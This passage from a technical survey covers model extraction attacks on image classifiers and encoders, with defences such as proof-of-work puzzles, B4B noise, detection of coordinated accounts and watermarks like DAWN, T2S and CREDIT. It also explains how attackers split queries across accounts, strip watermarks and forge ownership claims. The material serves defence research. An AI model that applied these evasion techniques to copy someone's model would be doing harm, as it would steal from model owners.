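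A simple formula combines the three measures. Suppose an account costs the attacker c to set up and can send T queries before it reaches a limit or the owner blocks it. If each query costs p, then n queries cost

n · p + ⌈n/T⌉ · c

where the brackets mean rounding up. If c is $10, for illustration, and T is 1,000, the accounts add $40 to the in-domain attack and $200,000 to the data-free one. A lower T would hurt the in-domain attacker more, but busy customers need a high T.

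### Making users solve puzzles

Proof of work makes a user's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. Dwork and Naor proposed the idea in 1993 to make sending junk mail require more computation. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues adapted it to defend against model extraction in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022).

Their puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The server sends a piece of text, and the user's computer tries different endings until the hash of the text and ending together begins with k zeros. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the search takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, and every extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

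The owner sets k according to how much information the user seems to have extracted. To estimate this, the owner divides the training data among many separate models, called teachers, and has them vote on each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any particular training image and so reveals little about the data. The method, called PATE, comes from differential privacy. It assumes random noise of scale σ in the vote counts and estimates the probability that the noise changes the winner:

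½ · Σᵢ erfc((n_w − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here nᵢ is the number of votes for class i, w is the winning class, and the sum runs over the other classes. The function erfc falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as its input rises from 0. For CIFAR-10, with 50 teachers and σ = 2, a vote of 48 to 2 gives a probability near zero, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives 24%. A higher probability means a higher privacy cost for the query. Out-of-domain images tend to split the teachers' votes, so they usually have a higher privacy cost.

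The owner then works out the difficulty in three steps:

1. From records of honest users, predict the total privacy cost that a customer would have run up after the same number of queries.
2. Take the difference x between the user's actual total and this prediction, ignoring its sign.
3. Set the solving time in proportion to 1.0075ˣ, and choose the number of zeros that takes about that long.

The time doubles whenever x grows by about 93. Because the sign doesn't matter, a user whose images are unusually easy also gets harder puzzles. This is probably why an attacker who altered handwritten digits took slightly longer than an honest user (91 seconds versus 84) despite having a lower privacy cost.

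### What each user pays

Dziedzic and colleagues measured how long honest users and attackers would take to query a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first row shows the accuracy of a copy trained on the honest user's queries.

| User | Queries | Privacy cost | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest user | 9,000 | 25,147 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
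| In-domain attacker (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 22,378 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Attacker with CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 29,584 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Attacker with CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 98,355 | 8.2 minutes | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with generated images | 20 million | 71.4 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.15% |

The in-domain attacker waits half a minute longer than without the defence and gets the best copy in the table. This happens because the experimenters defined an honest user as someone who sends randomly chosen in-domain images, so an attacker who does the same gets the same puzzles.

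The puzzles make the attack with 9,000 CIFAR-100 images take about 160 times as long, but the added computation costs little. At an illustrative 5 cents per processor-hour, the puzzles add about $1.20 to the attack with 30,000 images and $37 to the attack with generated ones. At Google's rate, the fees for the same queries would be $45 and $30,000. The attacker can also solve puzzles on many machines at once. If the owner made every puzzle 100 times harder, the attack with 30,000 images would cost $119 in computation, and the honest user would wait almost an hour longer for 9,000 answers.

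Attackers who know about the defence can look for queries with a low privacy cost. When Dziedzic and colleagues chose the images on which the copy was most certain, the privacy cost fell, but in most cases the copy's accuracy fell too. Knowing the exact privacy costs didn't help an in-domain attacker, because they hardly differ between in-domain images.

### Charging by how much of the feature space a user has seen

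*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) defends encoders, which are networks that return feature vectors instead of classes. It adds noise to the vectors, and the noise grows with the variety of a user's images. Most customers get hardly any noise because they typically use an encoder for one task, such as sorting clothes, and the vectors for that task lie close together. An attacker who wants a general-purpose copy has to send pictures of many different things, and so gets noisier vectors.

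B4B measures this variety by sorting feature vectors into 4,096 buckets. Random planes through the feature space are one way to do this. Each vector lies on one side or the other of every plane, and 12 planes give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Similar vectors usually land in the same bucket. If a user has filled a share E of the buckets, B4B adds random noise with standard deviation

σ = λ · (exp(ln(α/λ) · E/β) − 1)

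The main experiments used λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8. The noise is then 0.0002 when 30% of the buckets are full, 0.006 at 50% and 1 at 80%. Sending 50,000 images from an ordinary task filled less than 30% of the buckets, while 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs filled about 80%.

The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the original encoder or on copies of it.

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
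| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | CIFAR-10 images | 90.41% | 90.24% |
| Attacker with ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.72% |
| Attacker with ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.01% |
| Attacker with photographs from the web | 100,000 | 64.92% | 40.96% |

Against the B4B defence, an attacker who sent 100,000 photographs did worse than one who sent 50,000, because the later answers were so noisy. Attackers who noticed this could stop earlier or discard the later answers.

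### Where coverage is informative and where it fails

Coverage is more informative in feature space than in pixel space. The coverage monitor for tabular models multiplies together one range per input value, which does not work with thousands of pixels. B4B instead counts occupied buckets in feature space, where the encoder has already placed pictures with similar content near one another.

The number of buckets still has to suit the encoder. ImageNet photographs filled all the buckets after about 50,000 queries when there were 256, but never filled more than 40% of them when there were 16,384.

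The method relies on customers needing less of the feature space than attackers. That is plausible for a general-purpose encoder, but not for a single-task classifier, where customers and in-domain attackers send the same kinds of images. With an encoder, an attacker who wants a copy for only one task can still stay within that task's buckets, while an honest customer who runs a photo search engine would fill many buckets. Dubiński and colleagues set the limit at 80% to leave room for demanding customers. Lowering it to 30% cut the accuracy of a customer's CIFAR-10 classifier from 90.24% to 88.1%.

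B4B also does little against attacks with few queries. StolenEncoder needed only 2,500 queries to make a useful copy of a small encoder, although large encoders take many more. An attacker who sends 2,500 images can fill at most 61% of the buckets, which keeps the noise below 0.04. In a separate test, even noise of 0.1 made almost no difference to customers or attackers.

### Spreading the queries over many accounts

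In a Sybil attack, an attacker divides the queries among many accounts so that each account looks like an ordinary customer's. Dividing the queries doesn't avoid a per-query fee unless the owner gives each account some free queries. If every account comes with 1,000 free images a month, an attacker with 50 accounts can get 50,000 free answers a month.

Proof of work is easier to get around, because an attacker can split queries among several accounts. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker with 9,000 CIFAR-100 images had a privacy cost 4,437 above the honest user's. With 100 accounts, the excess would have been only about 44 per account, and the puzzles would have been only about 1.4 times (1.0075⁴⁴) as hard as an honest user's.

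Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing each puzzle on the cost of that query alone, so that the number of accounts an attacker uses doesn't matter, but they leave this for future work. This approach might not help much on CIFAR-10, where the attacker's images cost on average only 18% more than an honest user's. It could work better for digits and house numbers, where an attacker's ImageNet photographs cost about twice as much as honest queries.

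B4B gives each account its own secret transformation of the feature vectors, such as shuffling the numbers or multiplying the vector by a random matrix and adding a constant. A customer loses almost nothing, because a classifier trained on the transformed vectors adapts to them. An attacker with two accounts gets vectors that don't match, and has to send some of the same images from both accounts to learn how to convert one set into the other.

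If neither account's vectors contained noise, linear algebra could solve this conversion. For an encoder that returns 2,048 numbers, 2,049 suitable shared images would determine the conversion between two matrix transformations exactly. Noise makes the result less accurate. Turning the vectors into strings of bits also makes it less accurate and hides more, but it lowered the accuracy of a customer's house-number classifier from 75.47% to 68.42%.

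In tests with matrix transformations, a single account with 100,000 queries produced a copy that reached 12.01% on CIFAR-10. Splitting the queries between two accounts raised this to 39.56%, and splitting them among six gave 26.62%. Dubiński and colleagues say that splitting the same total among ten accounts would leave the attacker no usable data, since the conversion takes 10,000 queries per account. An attacker who can make more queries in total could add accounts without reducing the number of queries for each.

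### The campaigns reported in 2026

Attackers used far more than ten accounts in the campaigns against language models that companies and governments reported in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to train their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the attack's queries with other customers' requests.

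Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and information from industry partners, but it didn't publish the underlying data. It competes with the accused companies, and it used the report to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

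In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused Chinese AI companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies have copied American models since at least late 2024, that this copying is the core of their development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

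The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. That can't be right as written, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

Later that month, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning its models do before they answer. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, an average of four each, and had counted 15,000 users by July 28, when it stopped the campaign.

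OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this claim. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment but had not yet published a reply.

Even if the attributions are wrong, the number of accounts shows how few queries each one may need to send. PRADA can't test an account that has sent only four queries, because it needs more than 100 distances between queries. A rate limit low enough to stop an account at four queries would make the service useless.

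The recommended countermeasures therefore focus on links between accounts. Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated activity and tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information with one another and with cloud providers, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect copying. OpenAI banned accounts, strengthened its sign-up checks and fixed the flaw that had exposed the reasoning.

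### Finding or weakening coordinated accounts

Researchers have also begun to test traffic from many accounts together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (2026) describes a detector for batches of prompts that may come from many users, including batches that mix attack prompts with ordinary ones. Like VarDetect, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which it computes between the batch and honest traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) extends this to whole populations of real users in which as few as 0.5% work together, and to attackers who add ordinary queries or increase their traffic gradually.

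Pooling the traffic also dilutes the attack. If 0.5% of the queries in a batch belong to the attacker, the batch differs from honest traffic 1/200 as much as the attacker's queries alone do. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so the detector needs about 200², or 40,000, times as many queries to detect the attack in pooled traffic as it would if the attacker's queries were separate. In-domain images would still go undetected in a batch of any size.

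*FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, assesses each query separately by how likely it would be in normal traffic, so extra accounts give the attacker no advantage, as with Atli and colleagues' filter. But its designers tested it only against attackers who generate their queries. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) concerns the software that distributes queries among accounts. This software might reveal an attacker even when the queries look ordinary.

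*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes how to make extra accounts less useful without detecting them. Generative models use random numbers, so the same prompt can produce many different images or texts. The defence groups prompts by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. Every account's third prompt about cats, for example, gets the same random numbers. A customer with one account still gets fresh random numbers each time, but an attacker with 50 accounts gets similar answers from all of them.

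In the simplest case, where the model takes no prompt, 50 accounts that each request 20,000 pictures get the same 20,000 pictures. Their million answers contain no more information than one account's 20,000. The mathematical bound on the copy's extra error on new data is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent answers, so it is about seven times larger than with a million different pictures.

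The same paper tests the defence on a generator of ImageNet pictures, with a million queries from 50 accounts. It scores the copy by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real pictures and is lower for better copies. The score rose from 8.50 without the defence to 29.8 with fully shared random numbers. The score rose only to 9.20 when the accounts shared 70% of the noise and the system put about 70% of prompts in the right group, so the defence needs accurate grouping and strong sharing. An attacker could send all the prompts about one subject from the same account, which would restore the variety but make that account busier.

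### What carries over to image services

Sharing random numbers can protect image generators, but not classifiers or encoders, which normally give the same output for the same image. An attacker who sends different in-domain photographs from different accounts still gets a useful label for each one.

In-domain attackers also need far fewer accounts than the language-model campaigns used. At Anthropic's average of 670 exchanges per account, six accounts could make the 4,000 queries of the MixMatch attack. The data-free attack with 20 million queries would need about 30,000 accounts, more than Anthropic found in all three campaigns together.

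Anthropic looked for thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. That works for a general-purpose chatbot, but on a service that only classifies skin lesions, every customer sends thousands of similar queries. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are better clues there, because they don't depend on what the images show. Altering the answers of suspected attackers is riskier, since a false alarm could give a doctor the wrong diagnosis.

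Identity checks may work better for specialised image services than for chatbots. A company that sells a classifier to a few dozen hospitals can check each one before opening an account, which would be impractical for a service with millions of users. A hospital that passes the check could still copy the model using its own scans, but the owner would know which customers to suspect.

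## Proving that a model is a copy

When an attacker's queries look like a customer's, the owner may be able to act only after the theft, by proving that someone else's model is a copy. Asokan recommends this approach in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* because he considers current methods of preventing or detecting extraction ineffective. He helped design PRADA, the detector that fails to flag real photographs. The risk of exposure is meant to deter people from offering stolen models.

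Proving that a model is a copy requires a mark that the copy inherits from the victim model, even though the attacker trains the copy. Independently built models must not show the mark, and the owner or a judge must be able to query the suspect model.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 methods as versions of one procedure. The owner prepares a set of trigger images, usually paired with wrong labels, and publishes a dated cryptographic hash of the model and the triggers. The hash reveals neither, but it lets a judge check later that the owner hasn't changed them. In a dispute, the judge sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts how many answers match.

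### Why copying erases ordinary watermarks

The owner adds an ordinary watermark by training the victim model on the triggers along with the normal images. A large network can memorise a few hundred wrong labels without getting noticeably worse at its real task. Anyone who steals the weights file also takes the watermark.

An attacker who trains a copy from the victim's answers probably never sends a trigger, so the transfer set contains no examples of how the victim responds to one. The victim may also process triggers largely separately from normal images, in which case its answers to normal images reveal little about its response to triggers. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark of this kind on a CIFAR-10 victim that gave the chosen label to every trigger. A copy trained on 50,000 in-domain images gave that label to only 1.2% of triggers when the victim returned probability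 vectors, and to none when it returned labels.

Entangled watermarks tie the mark to the victim's real task. The owner adds a small pattern to ordinary images of one class, labels them as another class, and adds a term to the training loss that mixes the features of marked and unmarked images. An attacker who copies how the victim recognises ordinary images should then also copy the mark. In the same test, copies trained on the victim's output vectors matched 15% of the trigger labels, and copies trained only on its predicted labels matched 0.6%, so entangling the features helped only a little.

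### DAWN

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, put the mark in the answers instead of the victim model. The service gives a wrong answer to a few queries, and an attacker who trains on the answers teaches the copy those mistakes. The aim is to identify the copy, not to spoil it. For each query, the service takes these steps:

1. It calculates a 256-bit hash of the image using a secret key, so nobody else can predict the result.
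2. If the first half of the hash is below r · 2¹²⁸, where r is the share of answers to change, the service changes the answer.
3. The second half determines how the service shuffles the highest probabilities.
4. The service records the image and the false answer as a trigger for that account.

An attacker who repeats a query, even from another account, gets the same answer. Attackers could still expose false answers by altering an image slightly, so the service can hash a coarse summary of the image's features instead of its pixels. Szyller and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits but left it out of their main experiments.

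DAWN needed about 109 false answers, or one in 900, to protect a CIFAR-10 victim model against a Knockoff Nets attack that used 100,000 photographs. The victim's accuracy for customers fell from 94.7% to 94.6%. The copy repeated all the false answers and reached 88.41% accuracy, compared with 88.27% without DAWN. Because each account gets false answers to different queries, a match also shows whose queries the attacker used.

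### The odds of a chance match

Suppose the suspect is an independent model with ten classes, that it has a 1/10 chance of giving each trigger the registered wrong label, and that its answers to different triggers are independent. The chance that it matches the registered labels on all k triggers is then 10⁻ᵏ, or one in ten billion for ten triggers.

Copies don't always repeat every label, so the judge has to allow some misses. The chance of at least k matches among n triggers is

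P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · (1/10)ⁱ · (9/10)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers from n. For six or more matches out of ten, P is about 0.00015, or one in 6,800. That may sound convincing, but if the service has a million accounts with ten triggers each, a judge who tests every set would expect about 147 of them to match an innocent model. With 109 triggers, of which at least half must match, the chance for each set falls below 10⁻²⁵. Szyller and colleagues chose that number of triggers to allow for a million accounts.

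The assumed 1/10 chance of matching each trigger is probably too high for ordinary photographs, since a ten-class model with 95% accuracy gives any particular wrong label to about one image in 180 on average. Assuming that the matches are independent is riskier. If all ten triggers carry the same pattern and the same label, a model that happens to react to that pattern will match all ten, so the chance of a false match could be closer to one in ten than one in ten billion. The formula suits DAWN's triggers better because they are separate images with separately chosen labels. For patterned triggers, the owner needs to test many independent models instead of relying on the formula.

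### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses behaviour the victim model already has, so the owner doesn't have to retrain it or give false answers. One method uses adversarial examples. Many of these fool almost any model trained for the same task, so the owner has to find ones that fool only the victim and its copies.

To fingerprint a model, the owner trains copies on the victim model's outputs and independent models on true labels. The owner then alters images until the victim model and the copies assign them a chosen wrong label but the independent models don't. Asokan considers fingerprinting promising, but notes that this method takes a lot of computation.

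### Dataset inference and honest rivals

Dataset inference is a test for traces of the victim's training data in a suspect model. A network's training images tend to be further from its decision boundaries than new images are, and a copy may show some of the same difference. The owner measures these distances in the suspect model for some of the victim's training images and some public images. A small second model converts the distances into scores for how likely each image is to have been in the training set. If the two groups' scores differ significantly, the owner treats the suspect as stolen.

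This test can mistake an independently trained model for a copy if the two models' training data is similar. On Liu and colleagues' scale, the highest score among independent CIFAR-10 models was 90%, while the lowest among copies was 72.8%, so no threshold could separate all the copies from all the independent models. The scores also overlapped on ImageNet pictures and on faces, even though the researchers made those copies by retraining the victim itself, which should have kept them very similar to it.

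In-domain copying probably makes the problem worse, because a thief's copy and an honest rival's model may have learned from similar images, making them harder to tell apart. The test also counts a model as stolen if its maker independently used the same training images, so it makes little sense for public datasets.

### A watermark trained to survive copying

In T2S ("Tuning to Survive"), the owner simulates an extraction attack while training the victim model. The owner trains a copy on the victim's outputs, measures how well the copy has learned the watermark, and adjusts the victim so that the next copy will learn it better.

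Write V for the victim's weights, C for the simulated copy's weights, and L for the copy's error on the triggers. The copy learns from the victim's answers, so C depends on V, and the owner can calculate

∂L/∂V = (∂L/∂C) · (∂C/∂V)

The owner then updates the victim:

V ← V − μ(∂L/∂V + α · ∂U/∂V)

Here U is the victim's error on normal training images, μ is the step size, and α sets how much accuracy matters compared with the watermark.

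For CIFAR-10, Mei and colleagues added a pattern to 500 pictures of trucks and labelled them as frogs. They attacked the victim models with 50,000 in-domain images. The table shows the share of triggers that the copies gave the owner's label. SSW is an earlier method that also simulates the extraction, but uses the result to adjust the triggers.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10, vectors | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, vectors | CIFAR-100, labels |
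| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 0% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Entangled | 15.0% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| SSW | 89.6% | 72.4% | 92.7% | 34.8% |
| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 68.7% |

T2S lowered the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy from 90.05% to 89.54%. Models without the watermark gave the chosen label to 0.32% of triggers. The watermark transferred about as well when the attacker sent images from other collections. The choice of classes mattered more, as the match rate fell to 78% with cats labelled as dogs.

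### CREDIT and its guarantee

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares feature vectors instead of using triggers. The owner adds random noise to the victim model's feature vectors. In a dispute, the judge runs the same images through the victim and suspect models and estimates the mutual information between their vectors, which measures how much one model's vectors reveal about the other's. The suspect counts as a copy if this estimate is above a threshold τ.

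In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker queried images from the victim's own training set. CREDIT gave every copy a higher score than every independent model, for all four network designs. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, was therefore 100%. Four older methods had AUCs of 41% to 80%, but Shen and colleagues had to write their own versions of them. CREDIT lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 victim from 95.70% to 94.67%.

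In one test, an attacker tried to make the copy's vectors less like the victim's, accepting a loss of up to 10% of the copy's accuracy. The mutual information fell only from 2.29 to 2.20. In another test, independent models scored between 0.04 and 0.05.

Shen and colleagues describe the method as certified because they prove limits on its error rates. For n test images, the false alarm rate is at most

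exp(−2nτ² / C²), with C = 2(2k + 1) · ln n

where k is a setting of the mutual information estimator. The proof assumes that independent models score close to zero on average. With 1,000 images, as in the experiments, and k = 3, the smallest value they tried, even a threshold just below the copies' score of 2.29 gives a limit of about 33%. To guarantee that both false alarms and missed copies stay below 1%, with a threshold halfway between zero and 2.29, the judge would need nearly 40,000 images.

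The large measured gap suggests that the true error rates are much lower. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so an AUC of 100% doesn't show how well the certified threshold works. The guarantee also covers only independent models trained on unrelated data, not those an honest rival trained on similar images. The judge also needs the suspect model's feature vectors, which an ordinary classification service doesn't return.

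### Removing the mark

A thief can try to damage the mark by changing the copy. Mei and colleagues removed the smallest weights from copies of T2S victims. Removing more than half the weights sharply reduced the copies' accuracy, but the copies still matched over 90% of trigger labels until 70% of the weights were gone. Training a second copy on the first copy's answers didn't remove the mark either.

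Adding true labels had more effect. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the victim's probability vectors and the true labels, the match rate fell to 73.9% on CIFAR-10 and 80.7% on CIFAR-100. The change of network may explain part of the drop. This method suits an attacker who has in-domain pictures, because people can label them with the victim's classes.

DAWN's marks are easier to remove because they are isolated mistakes with no common pattern. Szyller and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited real images can remove them without losing accuracy, either by training the copy further or by making a second copy from it. They argue that most attackers have little suitable data, but that doesn't apply to an attacker with plenty of in-domain images.

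In-domain attackers also need fewer queries, so they collect fewer marks. At a rate of one false answer in 900, the MixMatch attack would collect about four marks in its 4,000 queries. Even if the copy repeated all four, an independent model would have a one in 10,000 chance of doing the same, which is far too high when the judge has a million accounts to test. To plant 109 marks in 4,000 queries, the owner would have to answer 2.7% of every customer's queries wrongly.

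### False ownership claims

Liu and colleagues, who include two of DAWN's designers, showed that a dishonest owner can also use these procedures to accuse an innocent rival. The accuser trains several models on data like the rival's, alters images until the models mislabel them, and registers the images with their wrong labels as triggers. Such adversarial examples often fool other models too, so even a model that the rival trains later may give the registered labels.

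In one test, the accuser registered 100 altered images. An independent CIFAR-10 model, with a different architecture and different training images, matched 94.3% of the labels. Under the independence assumption, the chance of 94 matches out of 100 is less than one in 10⁸⁵, so a judge who relied on that calculation would wrongly be almost certain that the model was a copy. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service matched about 68%.

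At the threshold that Liu and colleagues consider most realistic, false claims succeeded against all six methods tested, including entangled watermarks, DAWN and dataset inference. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods and proposes a new kind of fingerprint to resist such claims. Neither Mei and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested a dishonest accuser.

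The judge can respond by training independent models and rejecting any triggers that also work on those. The judge could also generate the triggers, but not for DAWN, because its triggers come from customers' queries. A rival can train a model to resist adversarial examples, and doing so cut the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and the training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

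In-domain images help an accuser make a false claim, just as they help a thief copy a model. Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has data from the same distribution as the rival's training data, and they leave open whether false claims would work against models trained on rare or private data.

### Copies that nobody else can query

A thief who sells access to a copy may try to recognise the judge's queries, since DAWN's triggers are among the images the thief originally sent. Szyller and colleagues suggest adding noise to the triggers, so that the thief has to compare each query with every stored image. With 100,000 stored images, that could take more than seven seconds per query.

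None of these methods helps if the thief keeps the copy private, a case that Szyller and colleagues exclude. Some thieves with in-domain inputs may also have the least need to publish a copy. For example, a hospital that copied a diagnostic model might use the copy only on its own patients. An attacker who wants a copy only to prepare adversarial examples also has no reason to let anyone else query it.
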